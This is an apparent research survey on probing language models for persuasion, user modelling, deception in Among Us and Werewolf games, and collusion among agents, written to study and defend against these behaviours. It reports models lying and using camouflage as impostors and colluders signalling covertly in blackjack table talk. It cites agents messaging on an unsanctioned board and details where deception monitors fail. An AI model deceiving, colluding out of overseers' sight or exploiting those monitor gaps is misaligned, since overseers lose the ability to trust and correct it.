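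The Overcooked results suggest that a model trained to persuade will learn to represent its listener, because different listeners call for different arguments. Good teachers and doctors also adapt to the person in front of them, so representing a listener isn't exploitation in itself. A persuader exploits a listener by taking unfair advantage of them, for example by choosing an argument because the listener is too frightened to see through it.

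### Three probes on finished conversations

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained linear probes to predict whether a listener had been persuaded, how the listener scored on five personality traits, and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. GPT-4o wrote both sides of the training conversations, about 100 per class. The team ran the conversations through a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, and trained the probes on activations from a late layer.

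They also tested the probes on two other collections of conversations. In PersuasionforGood, one person asks another to donate part of a small payment to the charity Save the Children, over about 20 turns. In DailyPersuasion, GPT-based agents try to persuade each other about everyday matters in about 10 turns. Most attempts in both collections succeed, so they had GPT-4.1 write more failed attempts.

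| Probe | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded or not, single messages (DailyPersuasion) | GPT-4o's labels | 91% accuracy |
| Persuaded or not, whole conversations (DailyPersuasion) | GPT-4o's labels | 95% accuracy |
| Listener's personality (PersuasionforGood) | Human annotations | Best method for extraversion, but not for conscientiousness or agreeableness |
| Persuader's strategy (PersuasionforGood) | GPT-4.1-Nano's answers | On most turns, closer than Llama's own answers |

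Always guessing "persuaded" would have done nearly as well as the 95% result, because the reported precision and recall imply that at least nine in ten conversations in this test ended in successful persuasion. The 91% in the single-message test is more informative because the two classes were about equally common.

The team also asked Llama directly whether the listener had been persuaded. Its accuracy peaked at roughly the same turns as the probe's and at nearly the same level. The probe's clearest advantage is speed, because it needs no extra pass through the network once the model has processed the conversation. For strategy, the probe's results were closer to GPT-4.1-Nano's than Llama's answers were, but that doesn't show that the probe was right. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only weakly on which strategy a message used, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement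 and 1 is perfect.

### Where in a conversation persuasion shows

In the conversations between people, the persuasion probe's AUROC was highest after the listener's messages at turns 8, 10 and 12, when people typically said whether they would donate, and lower during greetings and goodbyes. In DailyPersuasion, it stayed low for most of the conversation and then rose to 1.0 at the second-to-last turn. Listeners in that dataset tend to object to every argument and then give in at the end, which may reflect how GPT-4 writes such scenes more than how persuasion works.

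Writing style is probably not the main reason the probe could tell the failures from the successes. GPT-4.1 wrote many of the failures, so differences in style could have helped the probe separate them. But style would have helped from the first turn, and the probe did poorly early on.

The timing suggests instead that the probe mostly detects a decision the listener has already announced. In one failed conversation, the predicted probability of persuasion fell sharply when the listener wrote "I just can't see doing that", then rose again as the two exchanged polite goodbyes. Deleting "No" or "Not" from a message also strongly changed the prediction. A classifier trained only on the words might do as well, but the team compared the probes with prompting, not with such a classifier. An early sign that a listener is wavering would be more useful to a persuader, but the probe gives little indication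 of that before turn 8.

The personality probes may have a similar problem. In another failed conversation, the neuroticism score was highest in turns 2 to 5, while the listener was declining to donate. In a successful one, a request for more information lowered the agreeableness score. Across all the conversations, low agreeableness or high neuroticism in turns 3 to 5 identified many of the listeners who would not donate. But someone who has just refused will sound disagreeable whatever their personality, so the probes may be detecting the listener's current state rather than a stable trait.

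Jaipersaud and colleagues also found that the probes' scores for extraversion rose with their scores for emotional appeals, and suggest that extraverts may be more susceptible to such appeals. However, they computed these correlations only on successful conversations. To show that extraverts are more susceptible, they would need to compare how often emotional appeals succeed with extraverts and with other people.

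### Whose network the probes read

These probes read the activations of Llama-3.2-3B as it processed transcripts of finished conversations, not the activations of a persuader. The persuader was a person in PersuasionforGood and a GPT model in DailyPersuasion, and the team did not examine the GPT model's activations. Jaipersaud and colleagues call Llama a proxy and expect the method to be most useful when applied to a model while it is persuading someone.

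The results show that a transcript contains enough information for a small model to register that a listener has agreed. A persuader that processes the same words could register it too, but we can't tell from these probes whether it does, or whether that affects its next message. A probe on a model that only reads the transcript would also miss any information the persuader has from other sources, such as a customer's file.

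*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) measures the listener instead. At each turn, the method puts three yes-or-no questions to the model playing the listener, such as whether the persuader's approach is working on it, and computes

s = P(yes) − P(no)

for each one. The answers never enter the conversation, but they serve as rewards for training the persuader. They describe the listener's own attitude, and so reveal nothing directly about what the persuader represents. Still, a persuader trained on these rewards has good reason to learn to estimate that attitude.

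To study the persuader, an experimenter could have an open model do the persuading and read its activations just before it writes each message. In half the trials, the model's instructions would mention that the listener recently lost their job. The listener's messages would be the same in both halves, so they couldn't be used to tell the halves apart. A probe on the model's activations could do so trivially, because the job loss is mentioned in the model's input. The experimenter would learn more by removing that information from the activations and checking whether the model's next message changes.

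### A chatbot's picture of its user

Chatbots address people directly, so probing them avoids the problem of the onlooker. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They built a dashboard that displayed these predictions and let users change how the model represented them. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a later workshop paper by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reported similar linear directions in several open chatbots.

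The 2024 probes were right 94 to 98% of the time. But Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on nothing but short sequences of text from the same conversations, and it reached 92 to 98%. Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the remaining room for improvement it covers:

(probe's accuracy − text classifier's accuracy) / (1 − text classifier's accuracy)

For example, probes for whether a statement is true scored 0.97 on a type of statement they had not seen in training, where the text classifier scored 0.49, so they closed 94% of the gap between the text classifier's score and a perfect one. For the user probes, the text classifier's score was already nearly perfect. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal the user's traits, so Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user. This criticism applies to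 reading the user's traits, but a text baseline doesn't address the separate evidence that changing the activations changes the model's answers.

Real conversations reveal much less about the user. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained a language model to answer questions about the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. On real chats, this model identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% for Llama itself when asked directly.

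The better target for a decoder is what the model believes about the user, as with an opponent's type in a repeated game. The team inferred this belief from the model's behaviour, for instance by asking it to write a biography of the user and checking which gender it assumed. Their decoder matched the inferred belief 73% of the time.

A model's mistaken belief about a user can have obvious effects. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) translated the model's activations into text and found repeated references to the user being a native speaker of another language, well before the model replied. The researchers then found training examples that paired English prompts with foreign-language answers,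 which would explain the behaviour. Finding these examples was important because the translations of activations often contain false details.

### Intent, trust and distress

Age and income are less relevant to exploitation than whether a user is trusting or upset. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied 13 attributes, including the user's intent, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors and emotional state. They first asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user after it had processed a conversation. They then took its activations h at the end of the conversation and compressed them into 128 numbers,

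v = Ah

A second copy of the model received only the questions. The team added the compressed information to its activations h₂,

h₂′ = h₂ + Bv

and trained the matrices A and B so that the second copy gave the same answers as the first. Anything the second copy could tell about the user had to come through v.

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on explicit statements about a user work when the model has to infer the same things. They modelled these probes on *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), which tracked demographic information in activations over several rounds of conversation. The table compares the macro F1 of these probes with that of probes trained on the model's inferred beliefs.

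| Model | Explicit training, explicit test | Explicit training, inferred test | Inferred training, explicit test | Inferred training, inferred test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Part of this gap comes from the labels. The inferred test scored probes on predicting the model's own answers, and only the second set of probes were trained to do that. Even so, the fall from 0.99 to 0.43 is a strong reason not to trust a probe tested only on users who introduce themselves as "a trusting person".

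When the team edited v to change one belief about the user, Llama's answers changed accordingly in 78% of cases, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size. In one example, changing the user's inferred income from middle to low led the model to recommend cheaper travel options. The edits also changed 37% of answers about other attributes, so they were not very precise.

The directions for benign, trusting, error-tolerant and friendly users were also nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. The models seem to represent users on a single scale from hostile to well-meaning, and this scale also affects whether they refuse requests. A monitor meant to detect when a model has identified a gullible user might therefore raise an alarm for every friendly user.

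Evidence on vulnerability is more limited. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on four small models to identify posts about self-harm. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 0.97 on one set of 600 posts. On a second set, with less clear-cut labels, most of the posts the probes missed used figurative language, mentioned legal or news contexts, or referred to pop culture. The models processed isolated posts, so the results don't show whether a chatbot tracks a user's distress over a conversation or changes what it tries to sell them.

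### Adaptation and exploitation

Two of the conversations that Jaipersaud and colleagues reproduce show the difference between adapting to a listener and exploiting one. In one, Kyle is struggling after a breakup, and his friend Sophia suggests meditation and exercise. When he hesitates, she tells him that studies support both, and he agrees to try.

In the other, a listener declines to donate because money is tight at home. The persuader replies, "You can't even donate 0–2 dollars for other kids?", and later says that one of the children in the group is the persuader's own. When the listener asks how much of the money reaches the children, the persuader says 100%, but the listener still refuses. In another conversation about the same charity, a different persuader puts the figure at 86%.

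Both persuaders have learned that the listener is facing hardship, so a probe for hardship should respond to both conversations. Sophia's advice is meant to relieve the hardship, while the second persuader treats it as an obstacle and tries to overcome it with guilt and a doubtful claim. If this had worked, it would have been exploitation, even though the money was for charity.

Choi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that personalisation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. Kyle would presumably be glad that Sophia took his breakup into account, but the other listener would hardly endorse the pressure. The rule also catches a subtler problem with Sophia telling Kyle that she has been through the same thing, which would be false if a chatbot wrote it to a real person. But the rule is too strict for bargaining, where a buyer may not want the seller to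 adapt to them at all, even if the price is fair.

A monitor trying to distinguish the two cases would first need a reading from the persuader's own network as it chooses its message. It would then need to change that reading, say from "short of money" to "comfortable", and check whether the pressure disappears. This wouldn't be enough, because Sophia's advice should also change if she thought Kyle was fine, just as the cheaper travel tips depended on the user's income. The monitor would also need evidence about who gains if the listener agrees, whether the persuader's factual claims are true, and whether listeners in difficulty end up with worse offers than others. A probe for lying could help check the factual claims, provided it works on the persuader's network.

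The persuader's written reasoning is a poor substitute for this evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) notes that adapting to a user's expertise can be appropriate, but finds that models' reasoning doesn't always mention when they have used such a cue. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that Claude models behaved slightly differently when the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher, but their reasoning explicitly mentioned recognising the user in only 118 of 14,066 trials. An agent that adjusts its pitch to a listener's distress may likewise not mention doing so in its reasoning.

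## Deception among language models playing Among Us

Persuasion becomes deception when the persuader tries to make someone believe something false. The truth would get in the way of a deceiver's goal. A skilled deceiver also keeps track of what its listeners already believe, because an alibi that convinces most people will fail with a witness. The story experiments showed that language models can track a character's false belief separately from the facts. Games with hidden roles give models a reason to create false beliefs in one another.

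In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the video game of the same name. Five crewmates and two impostors move between the rooms of a spaceship. At each step, a player reads where it is, who else is in the room and what it has seen so far, then writes out its reasoning and picks an action from a list. Crewmates complete tasks, while impostors fake tasks, travel through vents and kill crewmates. When someone reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors talk for three rounds and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting both impostors. The impostors win by killing until the two sides are equal in number, or by lasting 50 steps.

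Each impostor's prompt names its partner and includes a warning to choose its words carefully because the others will vote. The prompt contains no instruction to lie and no examples of lying. Impostors often lied anyway, while crewmates almost never did.

An impostor can lie without modelling the other players. It might say "I was fixing the wiring in Security" at every meeting, regardless of who had seen it elsewhere. If it gave that answer only when nobody had seen it elsewhere, that would be stronger evidence of modelling.

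### Lying, deceiving and being an impostor

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso define lying as intentionally saying something factually incorrect, and deception as any statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead others for the agent's advantage. GPT-4o-mini rated each step of 400 games for both, and the researchers turned the ratings into yes-or-no labels.

The researchers then trained linear probes on activations from halfway through Phi-4, a 40-layer Microsoft model. The most important training data came from outside the game. One dataset, RepEng, contrasts honest examples with dishonest ones. Another pairs trivia questions with an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. On the game transcripts, the RepEng probe had an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. Probes of this kind kept an AUROC above 0.95 on deceptive statements even without the model's written reasoning.

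These scores are impressive for probes that had never encountered the game, but a detector that recognised only a player's role could do about as well. Suppose all seven players take three turns each, crewmates never lie, and the two impostors lie in four of their six turns. A detector that gives every impostor turn the same high score and every crewmate turn the same low score ranks each lie above the 15 crewmate turns and level with the two truthful impostor turns. Counting ties as half, its AUROC for lying is

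(15 + ½ × 2) / 17 ≈ 0.94

The real proportions may differ, so this shows only that 0.94 is not enough to rule out that the probe was reading the role. The overlap with role is even greater for the deception label, which Golechha and Garriga-Alonso note correlates strongly with being an impostor. They also acknowledge that the probes might react to words associated with the two roles. A better test would compare an impostor's lies with the same impostor's truthful statements.

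The probes failed on one dataset, which contained true and false trivia answers and no instruction to be dishonest. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone, even though the text it processed was false. If so, the probes detect something closer to a dishonest stance than to falsehood. Detecting such a stance would be more useful to an overseer, but a player whose prompt makes it an impostor may hold that stance even on turns when it tells the truth.

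### Sparse autoencoders

The researchers also tried a method that doesn't require training a new classifier. A sparse autoencoder, like the one Taş and Wagner used to refine their speed vector, rewrites activations h as a long list of features f, most of them zero at any moment, and then reconstructs the activations from the list:

f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)
ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the features,

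|h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

where λ sets how strongly the penalty favours short lists. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one recognisable concept. To find out which, researchers collect the texts that activate a feature most and have a language model write a label for it.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso took existing autoencoder features for Llama-3.3-70B and selected those that best separated honest from dishonest versions of the trivia answers. They then measured how well each feature distinguished impostors from crewmates.

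| Label of the feature | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud or deceptive behaviour | 0.675 |
| Four other features about honesty or factual answers | 0.500 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

The labels are a poor guide to which features work. The four in the middle may have stayed at zero throughout, which would explain their AUROC of exactly 0.5. The last feature is informative, but its scores run in the wrong direction, and reversing them would give an AUROC of 0.818. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it responds to analysing deception rather than committing it. This is plausible because crewmates spend the meetings trying to work out who is lying.

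When the researchers tried to make impostors more honest by changing such features, small changes had no visible effect and large ones made the model hallucinate. A later paper, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), reports much better results with a different method, which added an honesty vector to the activations of only the two impostors, again in Llama-3.3-70B. The crewmates' win rate rose from about 49% to about 95% with one version of the method and 80% with another. Neither version measurably reduced the model's abilities elsewhere, so the impostors probably lost because they became more honest, not because they played worse in general.

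The intervention shows that a model's honesty in this game can depend on a direction in its activations. But both the intervention and the probes concern the speaker's own deception. Neither the 0.99 nor the 95% is evidence of whether an impostor's network represents which crewmates suspect the impostor, which trust it, or what they would conclude from its alibi.

### Honest talk about lying

Deception probes have also done well outside games. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on cases where it deceived without being told to, for example about insider trading. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives their AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999. According to Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, the probes produce few false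 positives overall but also respond to honest text that discusses deception.

That weakness matters a great deal in Among Us, where nearly everything anyone says in a meeting is about deception. A crewmate who says "White is lying about the vents" may set off the alarm. Even a probe with only 1% false alarms would often accuse someone innocent. If five crewmates speak in each of three rounds, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per meeting is

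1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%

A probe with a strict threshold can also miss most deceptive cases. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe for falsification on agents that use tools under pressure. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive cases at a 2% false alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. The agents were Gemini models, and the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed their transcripts, so a probe on the deceiving model itself might do better.

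### Why labels for deception are hard to obtain

Testing a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such examples. Calling a false statement a lie requires knowing what the model believed when it made the statement, and calling it deceptive also requires knowing what the model was trying to achieve. Experimenters can instruct a model to lie, but then the lying and honest examples also differ in their instructions, so a detector could tell them apart without detecting the lie.

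The game's log solves part of this problem by recording where everyone was, but it doesn't record what the players believed. In a sample prompt that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso reproduce, an impostor has just travelled through a vent to Electrical, but the summary carried over from its previous turn still puts it in Medbay. If this player later claimed to have been in Medbay, the claim could be a lie or a mistake, and GPT-4o-mini would have to guess which.

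Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, focused more narrowly on knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. They count three things as evidence that a model believes a fact: the text it has just processed clearly states the fact, the model gives a different answer once the experimenter removes a pressure to lie, or its training required it to learn the fact. They built a training set of 163,016 transcripts, some from the Among Us environment, in which the text is usually enough to determine whether the model is contradicting something it knows.

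Their most persuasive test used two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have it, so the same denial was a lie from one model and honest from the other. A probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995, which a classifier that read only the denials could not have done. The models have different weights, so the probe could in principle have picked up some other trace of their training, but the researchers had trained it on many other kinds of lies. The probe was a small transformer that combined activations from several layers and many tokens, which makes it more powerful than the linear probes used on Phi-4.

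A probe's labels can also mislead when the truth and the expected answer coincide in its training data. In Jayabahu's experiment, a model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, and has to report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. The expected answer to an ally is always the truth, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't learn which of the two to read. When such a probe for the truth was tested on conversations with rivals in Gemma-2-9B, its AUROC was 0.006, which indicated that it was following the answer the model was supposed to give. The true bit was still readable inside the model, since a new probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered it perfectly. However, the prompt states the bit, so the new probe may only have found a copy of the input.

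Impostors do much besides tell lies. Milkowski and Weninger found in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that impostors rely more on equivocation than on outright lies. Berger points out in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) that a model can deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. Some deception involves no statement at all. In *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models that process images played a three-dimensional version of the game, and camouflage, such as imitating a crewmate at work, best distinguished winning impostors from losing ones. In the text version, too, 77% of actions involved no speech.

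### The instruction to deceive and the choice to deceive

Most training examples of deception come from models that someone told to lie, so a probe may learn to recognise the instruction. Kumar (2026), *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied single models and found that deception probes responded to a deceptive prompt whether or not the model went on to deceive. Mohsin and Rahman cite this study and raise the same problem for groups of colluding agents. Kumar's probes, on Gemma 3 models, had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but it fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Training on varied styles raised the average to about 0.98 on styles the probes had not seen. More varied data can evidently fix the sensitivity to style, but it can't teach a probe to distinguish the instruction to deceive from the model's choice to deceive if every deceptive example still contains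 the instruction.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and attributed 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the system prompt used to produce the training examples, far more than to the choice of layer or the rest of the training data.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared spontaneous and instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every system prompt described a situation and stated a fact, and the user asked about that fact. In the instructed condition, the prompt also told the model to be honest or deceptive. In the spontaneous condition, it gave the model only an incentive to deceive, and another model judged whether it had deceived. Luikham trained probes either on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, or on its answer. The table gives the mean of the accuracies on honest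 and deceptive answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training examples | Test examples | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed, answer | Instructed, answer | 100% |
| Spontaneous, answer | Instructed, answer | 98.0% |
| Spontaneous, answer | Spontaneous, answer | 93.4% |
| Instructed, end of prompt | Spontaneous, answer | 89.3% |
| Spontaneous, end of prompt | Spontaneous, end of prompt | 53.0% |

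The third row shows that a probe can detect deception that nobody asked for, and the last row strengthens this result. If the probe had only learned to recognise situations where the model was more likely to deceive, it should also have worked at the end of the prompt. Its performance there was close to chance, so the 93.4% must come mostly from something that appears as the model answers. The last row also suggests that the probe would be little use for warning an overseer before the model starts to lie.

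Probes trained on instructed deception did worse when the model chose to deceive, and much worse when they also had to name the type of deception. They identified only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of spontaneous omissions. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception were still related, with cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. In a small number of spontaneous fabrications, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the answers honest and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86% honest, compared with 35% for random directions.

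Among Us falls between Luikham's two conditions. Nobody tells an impostor to lie, but its prompt gives it a role it can hardly play honestly. Luikham's results suggest training a probe on the impostor's own choices, with its lies as positive examples and its truthful turns as negative ones.

### How an accusation changes a listener's belief

A probe for the deceiver's view of its listeners would need a different label, one for what a listener believes. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure this in Werewolf, a similar game in which villagers try to identify the few players who secretly belong to a wolf team. Language models played 200 seven-player games. From the discussions, the researchers extracted 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another.

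For each message, they reconstructed everything one villager had seen so far and gave it to the model under test. The model rated both the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). It then received the message and its earlier ratings, and reported how far each rating should move, again from −3 to +3. The team repeated this with 40 open models and model settings of up to 120 billion parameters.

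Before any accusation, the models rated wolves as more suspicious than villagers, by 0.8 points in the smallest models and about 1.3 points in models with more than 10 billion parameters. A direct accusation raised suspicion of the accused by 0.98 points on average when the accuser was a villager and by 0.74 points when the accuser was a wolf. The next table shows what happened when a wolf made the accusation, depending on how the listener had rated that wolf beforehand.

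| Listener's earlier view of the wolf | Accused, all models | Accused, largest models | Accuser, largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | +0.96 | +1.00 | −0.43 |
| Neutral | +0.53 | +0.60 | −0.25 |
| Distrusted | +0.14 | −0.12 | +0.47 |

A villager's accusation moved a listener's suspicion of the accused by 0.94 points, and a wolf's false accusation worked as well when the listener trusted the wolf. In the largest models, a listener who distrusted the wolf became more suspicious of it after the accusation. A wolf that could estimate each listener's trust could therefore choose when to accuse. By the same reasoning as for the Overcooked agents, a model trained by reward on this game should learn to represent that trust.

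These ratings are the models' stated answers, and their activations might encode a somewhat different belief, as they did in the repeated games. Showing the model its earlier rating may also have anchored the second one, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The ratings are still a better label than the listener's vote, because a vote combines a belief with a decision about strategy. In another set of Werewolf games, Gao, Yang and colleagues gave players role probabilities that a separate program calculated from game events (*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, 2026). The players' actions agreed directly with those probabilities only about 21% of the time.

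### Probing the deceiver's view of its listeners

The same measurement could provide labels for probing the speaker. An experimenter would pause a game of Among Us just before an impostor speaks and, outside the game, ask a copy of each crewmate how suspicious it is of that impostor. A linear probe would then try to predict the answers from the impostor's activations. Because every example comes from an impostor, detecting that role would not help the probe predict the answers.

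The probe would also have to match the impostor's view of a crewmate when that view is wrong. Suppose a crewmate sees the kill on the security cameras, and the impostor has no way of knowing. The crewmate is certain of the impostor's guilt, but a probe that reads the impostor's view should classify the crewmate as unsuspecting. If it classifies the crewmate as suspicious, it must be using some other cue, such as the crewmate's tone in the meeting. An input baseline trained on everything the impostor has observed would show how much of the probe's accuracy such cues could explain.

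A probe that successfully read what a speaker expects its listeners to believe could catch deception that a lie detector misses. An impostor that kills in Electrical and escapes through the vent to Medbay can truthfully tell the meeting, "I was in Medbay when the body was found." A lie detector should find nothing wrong with that statement, but the probe might show that the impostor expects its listeners to conclude, wrongly, that it was never near the body. The probe could also distinguish lies from mistakes, because a player that misremembers its location doesn't expect anyone to form a false belief.

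As with the landmark agents, the probe might be reading only the impostor's own plan, because an impostor that thinks a crewmate saw it will probably plan to accuse that crewmate first. An experimenter could test this by adding the direction for "this crewmate saw me" to the activations, for one crewmate at a time. If the direction represents what that crewmate knows, the impostor should drop an alibi the crewmate could contradict, but keep using it in meetings the crewmate can't attend. If the impostor accuses the crewmate whether or not the crewmate can attend, the direction more likely represents the plan to accuse.

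## Detecting collusion by combining probes across a group

Secret collusion is when AI agents work together toward an outcome their operator has not approved and hide it from whoever oversees them. Two impostors in Among Us can cooperate in a similar way by backing up each other's alibis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, which is a reason to take secret collusion seriously.

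A transcript may not reveal collusion, because every message can be defensible by itself. Suppose two stock analysts have agreed to promote a company. One praises its prospects, and the other raises reasonable doubts about its competitors. Only someone who knew about the agreement would object. Agents can also hide information in ordinary-looking text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that language models have done this without being trained to, while equally capable overseers monitored them.

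Rose, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, therefore looked for collusion in the agents' activations. They count two or more agents as colluding if they have communicated, directly or through others, and all take an action that the operator considers harmful. They would prefer to require that the communication caused the action, but checking this means rerunning the episode without the messages, which an overseer often can't do. They also leave intention out of the definition, because they care about the harm and not about how the agents value it. This makes collusion easier to label, but two agents that talk and then make the same honest mistake could count as colluders.

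### Committees, workplaces and a card table

The team's benchmark, NARCBench, has 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, such as auditing, hiring and medical ethics. In each one, four language-model agents discuss a choice between two options for three rounds and then make their recommendations. In one scenario, the committee decides which of two patients should receive a liver.

The team ran every scenario twice. In the control run, all four agents had honest instructions. In the collusion run, two of them had secret instructions to push for a particular option, and they agreed on their approach in a private channel before the discussion. In the liver scenario, the two colluding agents favoured the patient with the worse prognosis because the hospital's largest donor had asked for it. The team varied the names and wording between scenarios and gave some honest agents an aggressive manner,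 so that a probe couldn't detect collusion from forceful language alone.

For each agent, they recorded the activations at the last token of its public message and averaged them over the three rounds. They then trained a logistic-regression probe, a linear probe for yes-or-no labels, to distinguish colluders from honest agents, much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did for deception. Agent i's score, sᵢ, is how far its averaged activations lie along the probe's direction.

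The team trained a separate probe for each of four open models: Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and gpt-oss-20b. Agents did not always follow the secret instructions, so the team kept only the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders voted for their target and their messages showed coordination.

They then applied the probes, without retraining, to tasks with a different structure. Six resemble ordinary work: code review, stock recommendations, a software release pipeline, a shared knowledge base, a literature review and a newsroom. In the code review task, for example, one agent submits code with a security flaw, and its partner writes a thorough-looking review that mentions only cosmetic problems. The honest reviewers nearly always noticed the flaw, but the team still counted these runs as collusion because it wanted to detect attempts to collude.

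The last task is blackjack. One colluder tracks which cards have been dealt and uses casual table talk to signal to its partner whether the remaining cards are favourable. The partner adjusts its bets accordingly. Each pair invents its own code beforehand, so the probe can't learn a fixed vocabulary. Each of the 20 games again had a collusion run and a control run.

### From four scores to one verdict

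A probe gives each agent a score, but an overseer who doesn't know which agents might be colluding needs a verdict on the whole group. If only agents 1 and 2 could be colluding, the overseer could divide the probability of the scores if those two colluded by their probability if nobody did. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that no test of one fully specified hypothesis against another can do better than a threshold on this likelihood ratio.

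When any group might be colluding, there are many hypotheses. Among n agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, which is 11 for four agents and over a million for 20. The generalised likelihood ratio uses the group that fits the scores best, and an alternative is to average over all M candidate groups:

generalised ratio = max Λ(G)

average ratio = (1/M) Σ Λ(G)

Here Λ(G) is the likelihood ratio for group G. In the following example, which uses invented scores, honest agents' scores are normally distributed around 0 and colluders' around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores are independent. Each suspected agent then contributes a factor of exp(2sᵢ − 2) to Λ(G). If the four scores are 2, 1.5, 0 and −0.5, and the overseer considers only pairs, the ratios are as follows.

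| Suspected pair (invented scores) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 20.1 |
| Agents 1 and 3 | 1.00 |
| Agents 1 and 4 | 0.37 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 0.37 |
| Agents 2 and 4 | 0.14 |
| Agents 3 and 4 | 0.01 |

The generalised ratio is 20.1 and the average is 3.7. If the overseer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that some pair is colluding, and suspects all pairs equally, the average gives the correct odds that some pair is colluding, 3.7 to 1, or a probability of 79%. Reading 20.1 as odds would give 95%, which is too high because the overseer picked the pair after seeing the scores. The overseer can still base an alarm on the generalised ratio if they set the threshold by checking how high the ratio gets in honest groups.

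No test is best against every possible group. In this example, the best test for agents 1 and 2 depends only on s₁ + s₂, and the best test for agents 3 and 4 depends only on s₃ + s₄, so no single test is best for both pairs. Averaging is best if the overseer has the right probabilities for each group and the right model of the scores, but in practice the overseer will have neither. Three invented committees show how much the choice of test can matter.

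| Invented scores | Highest score | Top two minus bottom two | Generalised ratio (pairs) | Average ratio (pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.5, 0, −0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20.1 | 3.7 |
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

The second committee looks most suspicious by highest score, the first by the gap between its top and bottom pairs, and the third by average ratio. The third committee might be colluding as a whole, or a topic such as fraud might have raised everyone's score.

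Rose and colleagues tested five statistics. Peak Suspicion is the highest score, and Deception Split is the difference between the means of the top two and the bottom two:

split = ½(s₍₁₎ + s₍₂₎) − ½(s₍₃₎ + s₍₄₎)

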